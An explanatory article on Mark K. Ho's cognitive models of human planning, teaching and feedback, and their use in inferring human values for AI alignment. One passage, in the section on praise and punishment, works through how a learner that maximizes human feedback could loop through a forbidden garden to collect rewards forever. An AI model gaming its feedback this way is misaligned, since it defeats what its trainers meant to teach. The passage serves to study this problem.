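# Mark K. Ho: models of human planning and teaching, and their use for value alignment

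## Who Mark Ho is, and why machines might need models of human thinking

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want or value. People can rarely write down everything they want, so one approach is to have the system infer it from what they do, such as which route they drive, which of two options they pick, or how they correct a robot. But behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. A driver who passes the supermarket without stopping may not need groceries, may not have noticed the shop, or may have forgotten the errand. A machine that learns goals from behaviour has to assume something about how goals produce behaviour, and a wrong assumption can make it infer goals the person does not have.

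Mark K. Ho, a cognitive scientist at New York University (NYU), builds mathematical models of how people plan with limited attention, teach, and infer one another's intentions, and tests the models in experiments. Ho and Thomas Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, have argued that such models are useful to engineers whose machines interact with people.

Ho earned a degree in philosophy from Princeton in 2011 and a PhD in cognitive science from Brown University in 2018, along with a master's in computer science. Ho then held postdoctoral posts at the University of California, Berkeley (2018–20) and Princeton (2020–22), followed by a year as a faculty fellow at NYU's Center for Data Science. Ho was an assistant professor of computer science at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey in 2023–24 and has been in NYU's psychology department since 2024.

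### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Researchers in this area usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations a person could be in), a set of actions, a rule for what each action leads to, and a reward function $R$, which gives a number for each action in each state. The reward function stands in for the person's goals or values. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in every state. In the standard definition, which *HAVA* (2025), a paper on value alignment, also uses, the best policy is the one that maximizes

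$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write $Q_R(s,a)$ for the total reward that someone can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest $Q_R$.

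People do not, so modellers commonly add some randomness through softmax choice:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_R(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_R(s,a')/\tau\right)}$$

The better an action is, the more likely the person is to choose it, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The "temperature" $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and at high values they choose almost at random. Papers in this field use conflicting symbols, so from here on $\tau$ is the temperature, $\alpha$ is an exponent for how strongly a teacher favours informative demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is the set of weights on a person's attentional biases.

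Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the softmax rule in reverse. The machine sees a path, meaning a series of states and actions, and asks which reward function would have made that path likely. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(R \mid \text{path}) \propto P(R) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

The term $P(R)$ is how plausible the reward function was before the machine observed any actions. The product multiplies together the probability of each observed action if that reward function were true.

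An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Someone walks home by a road that takes 8 units of effort, although a path through a park would take only 5. The machine starts with two reward functions that it treats as equally likely. One counts only effort, and the other adds a penalty of 6 units to the park route, for a total of 11, because the person dislikes the park. With $\tau = 1$, someone who cares only about effort would choose the road about 5% of the time, and someone who also dislikes the park would choose it about 95% of the time. So after one walk the machine assigns a 95% probability to the person disliking the park, and after a second walk by the road, more than 99%.

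Now suppose that the person has never noticed the path. They would take the road whatever they felt about parks, so their walks provide no evidence about those feelings. A higher temperature does not fix this. With $\tau = 3$ the machine's confidence after one walk falls to 73%, but it climbs again with every repetition, because random slips average out over many walks, while the person's failure to notice the path affects every walk in the same way.

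### What Ho and Griffiths propose

Ho and Griffiths (2021) make the fullest case for better models in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review for engineers published in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* in 2022. They write that engineers regularly email or knock on the door to ask for the latest model of human behaviour in a format that will plug into a control system, and that Ho and Griffiths have to reply that there isn't one.

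According to Ho and Griffiths, cognitive science has partial models of two kinds. A forward model predicts what a person will do from that person's goals, beliefs and mental limits. An inverse model infers the goals, beliefs or limits from what the person does. Softmax choice is a simple forward model, and applying Bayes' rule to it gives IRL, an inverse model. People have inverse models too. Psychologists call the human ability to reason about other people's beliefs, desires and intentions "theory of mind". Ho and Griffiths point out that engineers can use research on this ability both as a design to copy and as a guide to how people will interpret what a machine does.

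They argue that a forward model should be accurate, meaning it predicts behaviour well in a given setting, and generalizable, meaning an engineer can apply it to a setting nobody has studied. By their account, the field has mostly gained one at the expense of the other.

Expected utility theory assumes that people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the best option. An engineer who knows what someone values can use the theory to make a prediction for any situation. But these predictions are often false, as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists began to document in the 1970s. Their work led to a long list of heuristics (mental shortcuts) and the biases they cause. The list can improve predictions in situations that psychologists have studied, but it gives little help in new ones, because it is hard to know which shortcut will dominate.

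Machine learning is another way to make accurate predictions, and Ho and Griffiths cite results from experiments in which people choose between two monetary gambles. Eleven numbers describe each pair of gambles, and the task is to predict what proportion of people will choose each gamble. In a 2015 competition with 90 training pairs, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning, and the winner was a collection of heuristics from the psychological literature. In a later competition with 210 training pairs, fairly generic machine learning methods did better.

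Peterson, Griffiths and colleagues then collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs. Their method was to fix the general form of a theory and let a neural network learn the rest. Under expected utility theory, for instance, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to

$$\exp\left\{\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)\right\}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$, and the network learns the utility function $u$. (This is softmax choice again, with the temperature absorbed into $u$.) Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, replaces $p_i$ with a learned weight $\pi(p_i)$, since people do not treat probabilities at face value. With all the data, a network free of any theory predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. But a model that mixed the classic theories did equally well, and it reached a high level of accuracy with far less data.

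Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions*, had reached a similar result by a different method. They trained networks first on artificial choices generated by psychological models, then on small sets of real choices. This gave the best predictions up to that time on two benchmark datasets. Theory seems to work as a substitute for data, which matters for alignment because nobody will have 10,000 examples of most of the decisions that people care about. However, all of this evidence concerns choices between gambles, and a model that predicts those well may be no help in predicting how someone plans a journey.

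### Deciding what to think about

Ho and Griffiths look to resource rationality for generalizability. This is the view that people make the best use of limited time, attention and memory, and it goes back to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality in the 1950s. An agent that tried to compute every possible outcome before acting would never act, so it makes sense to look for the way of thinking that gives the best results after accounting for the resources it uses. Many biases then look like side effects of using those resources sensibly. For example, someone who can imagine only a few outcomes of a decision does well to concentrate on the extreme ones. Their estimate is biased, but it varies less from one attempt to the next.

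Researchers model this as a second MDP, called a meta-level MDP, on top of the ordinary one. Its actions are computations, such as imagining an outcome or looking again at an option, plus the choice to stop thinking and act. Its states are what the person has worked out so far. Each computation subtracts from the reward, and whatever the person finally does adds its value. Solving this MDP predicts what people will think about, in what order, and when they will stop.

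Ho and Griffiths illustrate it with a study by Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in which people chose among three snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The model treats each moment of looking at a snack as a noisy sample of how much the person would like it, drawn from a bell curve around the true value. The solution to the MDP predicts which snacks people look at and in what order. For example, it predicts that people look longer at the snacks they value more, because those are still in contention and more information about them is useful.

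The approach keeps the generality of expected utility theory because it still derives behaviour from a principle of optimal choice, now applied to choosing which computations to perform. But the modeller must also specify which computations are available and how much effort each one takes, and the predictions depend on these assumptions. Experiments have to supply those details, and Ho's studies of how people simplify a problem before planning are an attempt to do so.

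This leads to the proposal that matters most for alignment, which Ho and Griffiths call inverse resource rationality. Experiments have found that adults, children and even infants interpret other people's actions as attempts to get something they want with a reasonable amount of effort. If expected utility theory describes people inaccurately, then perhaps people don't rely on it to interpret one another, and instead allow for limited thinking. Some evidence supports this. In work to which Ho contributed, people inferred what someone prefers from both what they chose and how long they took to choose it. A quick choice and a slow choice of the same item can indicate different preferences, but ordinary IRL would treat them identically.

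Ho and Griffiths present this as a direction for research and say that progress will depend on better forward models, especially of planning. The review also covers people as teachers, who act differently when showing a task than when just doing it, and who use rewards and punishments to communicate. It begins and ends by stating that engineers have no unified model of human cognition and decision-making to draw on.

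### Large learned models of human choice

That statement is several years old, and a large group that included Griffiths has since made a serious attempt to change the situation. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices. They named the result Centaur.

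They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur beat specialized cognitive models, each designed for one kind of task, in all but one of the experiments that compared them. Its average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialized models. This means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice the person then made, and the specialized models about 57%. Centaur also did well on tasks that differed from its training data. On a learning task whose cover story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, it scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the cognitive model. On a gambling task with three options, it scored 0.42 against 0.98, although the training data only had versions with two options or more than three.

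Judged by prediction across many laboratory tasks, Centaur goes a good way towards the general forward model that Ho and Griffiths told engineers they could not have. Critics doubt that it makes its predictions by modelling how people respond to a task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports experiments that separate information about the task from the record of a participant's earlier choices. Centaur still outperformed the specialized models without the task information, but on other tasks it did worse than they did without the earlier choices. On this analysis, much of its advantage comes from regularities in how one choice follows another. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes a similar check, in which Centaur received no instructions, no context at all, or misleading instructions. No person could have done the tasks properly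 with that input, yet Centaur generally kept its lead.

Binz and colleagues have evidence that Centaur has learned more than how to continue someone else's pattern. When it played a two-option gambling task with only its own previous choices to go on, it scored 54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored deliberately about as much as they did. But a predictor that relies heavily on a person's history will look best in long, repetitive experiments, and the decisions that matter for alignment are often made only once.

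Other critics object that even perfect prediction would not amount to a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs does not show that a system works as people do, and that a proper assessment would also examine its internal structure. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes the dataset as a resource but doubts Centaur's contribution to theory.

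This second group of complaints matters more for value alignment than for engineers who only want forecasts, who could ignore it. Ho and Griffiths say that, for engineers, the exact mechanism may matter less than good predictions. But to infer values, a machine needs a model of what a person would choose *if they wanted* one thing or another. Centaur estimates what a person will choose in a given situation, and it does not explicitly represent what someone wants separately from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. It might correctly predict that a tired driver will miss the exit without showing whether the driver meant to take it.

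Centaur may be most useful as a tool for building models that do draw the distinction. In a case study, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple, readable model got wrong. They used these choices to improve the simple model until it predicted as well as Centaur. Ho and Griffiths had recommended this kind of technique in their review. Their admission therefore still holds for inverse models, though it now looks too modest about prediction alone.

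### The argument for alignment

Put together as an argument about value alignment, the case runs as follows:

1. A machine that is to give people what they want has to find out what they want, and much of the evidence is in what they do.
2. Behaviour is evidence about wants only in combination with a forward model of how wants lead to behaviour.
3. The usual forward model, optimal choice plus random noise, is wrong about people in systematic ways.
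4. Systematic errors in the forward model can turn into errors about what people want, and more observations of the same kind will not correct them.
5. Cognitive science can supply forward models that are more accurate than the usual one and still apply to new situations.
6. Machines that infer values from behaviour should therefore use realistic models of human thinking.

Ho has not published the argument in this form. Ho and Griffiths do say that autonomous systems should ideally help fulfil people's needs and desires, that this requires inverse models, and that forward models are an ingredient of inverse models. They say flatly that the assumption of human rationality is false, but they are more guarded about how much cognitive science can deliver, and offer resource rationality as a promising framework. The claim that errors can persist however much the machine observes is an inference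 from Bayes' rule, like the one in the example of the walk home. The claim is only that errors can persist, because some errors in a forward model are harmless. For example, if a bias makes every candidate reward function equally bad at explaining a path, the ranking of the candidates does not change. Experiments are needed to find out how often the errors do harm.

The review is about robots and other automated systems, mentions value alignment only in passing, and does not discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Other researchers have since made the connection to AI safety more directly. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent proposals on AI safety use resource rationality because AI systems must align with humans whose cognitive abilities are limited and whose preferences may not be rational. If those preferences are not rational, that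 would be a problem for any form of IRL, because IRL assumes there is a reward function for the machine to find.

Ho appears to have given no interview or talk devoted to AI risk. The closest is the end of the lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, where Ho quotes Tversky's joke that his colleagues study artificial intelligence while he studies natural stupidity, and asks how to develop AI systems that "complement, rather than enhance, our natural stupidity". Otherwise, Ho's views on alignment appear in technical papers, including a 2024 conference paper with Rane, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, *Concept alignment as a prerequisite for value alignment*, and a 2025 paper on inferring people's biases by modelling what they pay attention to.

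## Experiments on how people teach by demonstration, reward and punishment

IRL usually assumes that the person it observes is just doing a task. But people often behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. For example, someone teaching a beginner to cook chicken may deliberately wash their hands where the beginner can see. A machine that learns from people may therefore need a forward model of teaching as well as one of ordinary action. Starting in 2016, Ho and several colleagues ran experiments to build a model of teaching.

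### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, derive their model of teaching in three steps. They begin with someone who is only doing the task and who picks each action by the softmax rule, which gives every path $j$ a probability under each reward function $R$. Next they add an observer who assumes that the person is just doing the task and applies IRL to the path. Call the observer's resulting belief in a reward function $B(R \mid j)$. Finally, a teacher anticipates that inference and favours paths that would lead the observer to the right answer, choosing each one with probability

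$$T(j \mid R) \propto B(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks paths at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher concentrates on the most informative one.

An appendix to the version that Ho and colleagues posted in 2026 proves that showing and doing can differ even when every path ends at a goal. In a grid three squares wide and two high, a person starts in the middle of the bottom row, and goals X and Y are in the top corners. Two short paths lead to X, one up the middle and then across, the other across and then up the side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who wants X takes each path with probability 0.45. Someone who wants Y ends up at X by mistake with probability 0.09 by the middle path and only 0.01 by the side path, because going up the middle is also a sensible way to start towards Y.

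If X and Y were equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees the middle path assigns X a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.09), or 0.83. An observer who sees the side path assigns it 0.45/(0.45 + 0.01), or 0.98. A teacher with $\alpha = 5$ weights each path by this probability raised to the fifth power, which gives about 0.40 for the middle path and 0.90 for the side path. The paths to Y get almost no weight. The teacher therefore takes the side path about 69% of the time, although both paths are equally good for someone who only wants to reach X.

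With $\alpha = 1$ in the same formula, the teacher goes to the wrong goal about 9% of the time, because the formula includes only the observer's belief and not what the teacher gains or loses on the way. Later versions of the model correct this by giving the teacher the ordinary reward plus a bonus for each step that increases the observer's belief in the truth.

To test the model, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had usable data from 59. Each participant moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one held the reward. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching it. The "showing" group earned a bonus based on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but didn't know where the reward was. For two of the goals, the model predicted that one direction of approach would be clearer, and the showing group used it on an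 average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but the showing group swerved more on the way to it. Ho and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the data, and suggest that swerving might signal a direct approach to the goal.

A second experiment, with usable data from 58 participants, used a grid of coloured tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it wandered over several safe colours and went back and forth across the boundaries between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. The teaching model explained this behaviour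 better than a planner with more random noise did.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which had no information about whether anyone was teaching. It estimated the rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing. However, people lost no points by wandering over safe tiles, and the two groups earned about the same number of points, so the experiment could not measure how much people would give up to make themselves clear.

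### How observers interpret a demonstration

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, addressed that question and also studied the people watching. In one experiment, observers saw 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile game and judged which colours were safe. Watching someone who was showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. (The demonstrations appear to come from the same 58 people as in 2016, so this is new evidence about observers but not about demonstrators.)

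In another experiment, teaching could lose participants points. Eighty new participants crossed grids, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile they landed on. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next square. Strong jumpers did so three-quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time, and participants knew which kind they had. Those who had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong jumped more often than the others, and more of their jumps risked landing on red.

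The risky jumps are the paper's best evidence that demonstrators think about an observer's reasoning. An observer who only counts successes and failures learns just as much from a safe jump, but one who thinks about intentions also learns from the attempt itself, because nobody would try to jump over a red tile unless they expected the jump to work. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, teachers made extra risky jumps only when they were planning for an observer who thinks about intentions.

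These demonstrations more than doubled the odds that observers would identify the jumpers correctly. Telling the observers that the demonstrator was communicating made no detectable difference this time, possibly because there were only two possible answers. In both experiments, most of the benefit came from what the teacher did, and little from the observers knowing they were being taught.

### Should a machine assume that someone is teaching it?

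Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that building the teaching model into a machine, so that it can infer more from each demonstration, is riskier than it looks. They call a person "literal" if they are simply doing the task and "pedagogic" if they are teaching, and they label a robot by which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Now the robot sees someone use the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability of grass being allowed from one half to one third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes the person is teaching and a teacher would have used the grass. That conclusion may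 be wrong if the person was not teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry holds in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Write $u$ for the payoff, with one letter for the human and then one for the robot, L for literal and P for pedagogic. So $u_{PL}$ is the payoff when a teacher meets a literal robot. Then

$$u_{PP} \ge u_{PL} \ge u_{LL} \ge u_{LP}$$

The proof combines three inequalities. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as the literal robot does. A teacher by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with one as the pedagogic robot does. Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is therefore at least as bad as wrongly assuming that they aren't. The pedagogic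 robot could still do better on average if nearly everyone teaches, so the proof doesn't settle which robot to build.

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile data from 2016. The literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even from the people who had been asked to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. This happened even though the teaching model had been tuned to these demonstrations. It was partly because people varied. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the "doing" group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the "showing" group. In simulations, that much variety reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. The pedagogic robot should still have been more accurate, and Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in ways nobody had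 identified.

They make a further point that bears on the whole case for better forward models: a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. Suppose that people have goal A or goal B and can do one of three things. In nine observations, goal A led to the first action twice and the second action once, while goal B led to the second action twice and the third action four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A rival model agrees about A but swaps the probabilities for B, so that the second action has probability 2/3 and the third 1/3. The accurate model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the rival does. But only the second action leaves any doubt about the goal. When it occurs, the accurate model puts the chance of B at one half and the rival puts it at two thirds, and B was the goal in two of the three cases. The rival therefore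 gives the true goals a higher overall probability, 0.148 against 0.125. (A misprinted exponent in the paper's proof obscures this, but the claim is correct.)

The example depends on the machine's starting probabilities for the goals. Both models start with A and B equally likely, although B occurred twice as often, and the rival model's error about behaviour happens to offset this error. If the starting probabilities match the data, the accurate model is also better at inference, by 0.148 to 0.128. A more realistic model of human thinking therefore doesn't guarantee better inferences while other assumptions are wrong, so engineers need to test the inferences directly.

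Milli and Dragan do not dispute that people who show a task are easier to learn from, but they suggest focusing on building robots that people find easy to teach.

### Praise and punishment as signals

People also teach by praising and scolding a learner. The obvious way for a machine to use this feedback is to treat it as reward and maximize it, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Social Is Special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) presents a theoretical framework for teaching with such feedback. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether people's feedback would work on a learner that maximizes it.

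Participants trained cartoon dogs to walk across a grid of nine squares, from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right. The dog had to go up the left side and along the top to keep out of a garden that filled the other four squares. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. A dog that walks straight to the house collects 4 points and the lesson ends. A dog that maximizes points can do better by taking three correct steps along the path, cutting down through the garden for two punishments, and stepping from the garden back to the start for another reward. Each loop gains it 2 points, and it can repeat the loop forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever is worth about 34 points and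 walking to the house just under 4. A dog that treats the feedback as information about which steps are right goes to the house instead.

Participants did create such loops. In the first experiment, each of 39 people reacted to 24 steps, each by a different dog. For 36 of them, the feedback contained at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile, judging by the participant's own account of what dogs like. The six-step loop through the garden earned +1.20 on average. The results were similar when Ho and colleagues limited some people to physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and others to scolding and praise. Loops appeared for 36 out of 40 people in the physical group and 35 out of 40 in the verbal group.

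Ho and colleagues also tested whether people reward early steps generously and then cut back, as a good trainer might. They had people train a single dog programmed to improve regardless of the feedback. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop and still earned +0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the figure fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. This result supports their view less strongly, because it suggests that people do gradually remove the incentive to loop. Ho and colleagues reply that rewards for correct steps along the path never reached zero, and that anyone who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made it unprofitable. In a third set of experiments, people trained live algorithms, some of which maximized feedback while others treated it as a signal. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people are strongly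 inclined to use feedback to communicate.

The loops could also arise because people intend their praise as an incentive but are bad at designing incentives. The questions about what dogs like only partly rule this out, since someone can know that a dog would accept two scoldings to get three praises without noticing that their own feedback lets it do so. Separate evidence on punishment favours the view that people use feedback to communicate. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that sends a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that makes them worse off.

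The differences between teachers may matter more than this dispute for a machine that learns from them. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their feedback, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither theory had predicted. Praise from the first group therefore means that a step was correct, while praise from the second means only that the dog is on the path.

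MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017) developed COACH, a learning algorithm that treats feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behaviour. If people give feedback this way, they should praise the same action less as the learner improves, and they roughly did so when training a virtual dog whose behaviour improved.

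### Teachers who do not model the learner

In *Planning with theory of mind* (2022), Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman place these findings in a wider account of theory of mind. Psychologists have traditionally explained theory of mind as a way to predict what other people will think and do. Ho, Saxe and Cushman argue that people also use it to plan how to change what others think and do, and that planning demands more than prediction does. Someone can predict a colleague's habits from experience alone, but to correct a colleague's mistaken belief in a new situation, they need some idea of what caused the belief and what evidence would change it. The risky jumps are a simple case of such planning, because the demonstrator chooses an unusual action to change someone's beliefs.

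This kind of planning takes effort, so people may often avoid it. Sevan Harootonian and colleagues studied when they do in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted in July 2026, according to the Niv Lab (2026) at Princeton. ("Mentalizing" means reasoning about someone's mental states.) In their task, a learner moves down a network of points worth different rewards but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and can reveal one connection. A teacher who models the learner works out which connections the learner probably lacks, then picks the connection $x$ with the highest expected benefit:

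$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid \text{route})\,\left[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\right]$$

Here $K$ is a set of connections the learner might know, and $V(K)$ is the most reward the learner can collect with that knowledge. A much easier method is to ignore the learner and reveal the connection between the two most valuable points.

Some teachers' choices fitted the full calculation, while others' fitted a shortcut. Teachers relied more on the shortcut after practising on networks where it worked. When they first had to mark three connections that the learner might not know, they taught better, and they kept teaching better after this exercise stopped.

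In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), Harootonian, Ho and colleagues gave the task to a range of language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full calculation best described most models' choices, and the models used shortcuts less than people did. The exercise that helped people did not reliably help the models, and practice with extra exercises made some of them teach worse afterward.

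The human results could plausibly explain the mixture of teachers in Milli and Dragan's analysis, although the tasks are quite different. If some people asked to teach never consider what the learner knows, a machine that assumes they do will infer hints that they did not intend. The shortcut also biases teaching towards whatever is most valuable, so more lessons from the same teacher would not average out the errors.

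### From grid games to teaching machines

In the demonstration experiments, the two groups were given the same grids and differed only in their instructions and bonuses, so the experiments are good evidence that intending to teach changes how people act. Each group had roughly 30 to 40 people, which is too few to reliably show how often people teach this way outside the laboratory or how much teachers differ.

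The people who gave demonstrations also believed they were teaching another person, and the feedback experiments presented the learners as dogs or children. People might treat a robot differently, especially after seeing how it responds. The experimenters also always supplied the goal. Participants had to convey which of three colours were safe, and the learner model already contained all eight possibilities. In value alignment, the values have to come from the person, who may be unsure of them, and the machine's list of possibilities may not include the right one.

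Despite these limits, an engineer can ask people to show a task and give their demonstrations to an algorithm that assumes they were just doing the task. In the coloured-tile game, this worked better than learning from ordinary behaviour, and the machine did not have to work out who was teaching.

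## Experiments on how people simplify a problem before planning

The people a machine observes are usually not trying to teach it. Interpreting their behaviour requires knowing what they had in mind when they planned. In the example of the walk home, the machine went wrong because it assumed the person knew about the path. Ho's experiments on planning test whether a model can predict which parts of a problem people take into account.

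In *The value of abstraction*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019) ask how people make good decisions in complex situations despite limited space, time and data, and how artificial systems might do the same. An abstraction is a description of a task that omits some details. It can save a lot of work, because each detail multiplies the number of possible situations. If ten things can each be in one of two states, there are 1,024 possible situations, but a planner who ignores five of those things has only 32 to consider. Any agent with limited computing power can benefit from abstraction, provided the details it ignores don't matter much.

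Psychologists have mostly studied how people shorten the search for a plan, such as by thinking only a few moves ahead in chess. They usually assume that the player has the whole board in mind. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2022, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people also control what they have in mind. A chess player might think only about how a few of the pieces interact. They call such a simplified version of a task a construal and compare it to a map. Cyclists and drivers need different maps of the same town, and a satellite photograph would show both of them much more detail than they need.

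### Value-guided construal

The theory has two nested loops. In the outer loop, a person chooses a construal. In the inner loop, they work out the best plan for the task as the construal describes it. A construal $c$ is a set of causes and their effects, such as "if I walk into the sofa, I stop". Each effect $f$ assigns a probability to every next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the person plans as if only the effects in the construal existed:

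$$P(s' \mid s, a, c) = \frac{\prod_{f \in c} f(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{x} \prod_{f \in c} f(x \mid s, a)}$$

Dividing by the sum over every possible next state $x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The plan then has to work in the real task. Someone who remembers that the coffee table will move if they pull it, but forgets about the sofa, may plan to drag the table backwards across the room. The plan works in their head, but in the room they back into the sofa. Ho and colleagues therefore define the value of representation of a construal as

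$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan made with the construal, $U(\pi_c)$ is what that plan earns in the real task, and $|c|$ is the number of elements in the construal. In their maze experiments each step costs 1 point, so keeping one more obstacle in mind costs as much as walking one more step. Ho and colleagues chose this exchange rate for simplicity and did not measure it.

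Suppose a maze has two obstacles. A plan that ignores obstacle A scores −30 in the real maze, and a plan that allows for it scores −10. Allowing for obstacle B does not change the score.

| Construal | What the plan earns | Obstacles held in mind | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| A only | −10 | 1 | −11 |
| B only | −30 | 1 | −31 |
| A and B | −10 | 2 | −12 |

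The best construal contains only A. People choose among construals by the softmax rule, with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{VOR}(c)/\tau)$. The chance that they have an obstacle in mind is the total probability of the construals that include it. With $\tau = 1$, a person includes the useless obstacle B about 27% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, which Ho and colleagues fixed before collecting data, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. People almost always include A at either temperature.

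### What people remember of a maze

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same cross in the middle and a different arrangement of obstacles. In the first study, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated every obstacle on an eight-point scale for the question "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" Awareness ratings were about 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation increase in an obstacle's predicted chance of being in the construal.

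These ratings might have reflected what people encountered along the way. In a second study, with 162 people, the obstacles vanished after the first step but still blocked movement, so people had to plan the whole route beforehand. On half the trials, the maze ended after two steps and the ratings began immediately. The theory predicted awareness nearly as well under these conditions.

Obstacles that matter to the plan tend to be close to the route, so people might notice them only because they are nearby, without forming a construal. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes with obstacles that matter to the plan but are far from the best path. In a lecture, Ho compares them to a truck blocking a distant bridge. A driver who knows about the truck takes another road because of it, and so never goes near it. After each maze, 78 people saw a green obstacle and a yellow one and had to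 say which had been in the maze. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the predicted chance that the obstacle was in the construal.

Two control groups answered the same memory questions without having planned anything. The first group of 88 people looked at the mazes for as long as the original participants had, but only to watch for a red dot. If some obstacles are easier to remember because of their shape or position, this group should have remembered them too. The other 80 people collected "breadcrumbs" along the same routes as the original participants, which shows how much people remember just from moving past things. When Ho and colleagues accounted for both groups' average answers, the theory's coefficient for recall fell only from 0.65 to 0.58. With similar control groups for awareness ratings of the same mazes, it fell from 0.18 to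 0.05. Looking and moving could therefore explain most of the pattern in the ratings, so the recall test is much better evidence that planning affects what people remember.

Memory tests come after planning, so Ho and colleagues also tried to observe planning as it happened. People could see an obstacle only while the mouse pointer was over it, and they had to finish looking before they moved. The theory predicted which obstacles people uncovered and for how long, for 167 people on the original mazes and 179 on the mazes with important distant obstacles. The pattern therefore does not appear only when people look back on a maze. But hiding the obstacles also changes the task, because people cannot know whether an obstacle matters until they have uncovered it.

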